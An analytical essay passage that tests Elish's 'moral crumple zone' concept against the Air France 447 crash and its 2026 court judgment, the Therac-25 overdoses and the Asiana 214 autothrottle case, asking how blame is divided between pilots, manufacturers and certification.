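Elish is right that certification paid too little attention to the handover. But her concept applies only if the blame is misplaced, and the pilots of Air France 447 had more control than "limited" suggests. The aircraft responded to their inputs throughout, and other crews in the same position kept flying. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, but thinks the system had disempowered them. She also gets some details of the aircraft wrong. For example, she writes that only one pilot can control an Airbus at a time, but the A330 adds the two sidestick inputs together.

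The 2026 judgment seems at first to refute Elish's argument. Airbus tried to blame the crash entirely on the pilots, much as Elish would predict, but the court refused. The French pilots' union SNPL (2026), which had joined the case as a civil party to speak for pilots, welcomed the decision as proof that the crash could not be reduced to an isolated human error. The court also examined the certification system and treated the severity rating as a fault in its own right, so certification did not leave only the pilots to blame.

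But the case was easy for the court in one respect, because all three pilots had died and the judges never had to choose between convicting a pilot and convicting a company. Elish also said explicitly that she was writing about public perceptions of blame, especially in the United States, not legal liability.

She also expected moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. The harm came to light slowly, and by the time the press reported it, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Air France 447 fits her expectation over a longer period. American headlines in 2012 concentrated on the pilots, and the headlines in 2026 named the companies. But two of the three French decisions on whether the companies were liable had gone in their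 favour. If the case had ended with either, the pilots' errors would have remained the most prominent part of the official record.

Asiana 214 may be the better example. No equipment failed, the autothrottle met its certification standards, and Boeing blamed only the crew. The Christian Science Monitor's headline blamed the pilots, though the article's second paragraph reported the NTSB's criticism of the autothrottle. The pilots bear some responsibility, since they had a working airspeed display in front of them. But the only official penalty for how the flight was operated was against the airline, and the FAA did not require Boeing's fix to the autothrottle until 2024.
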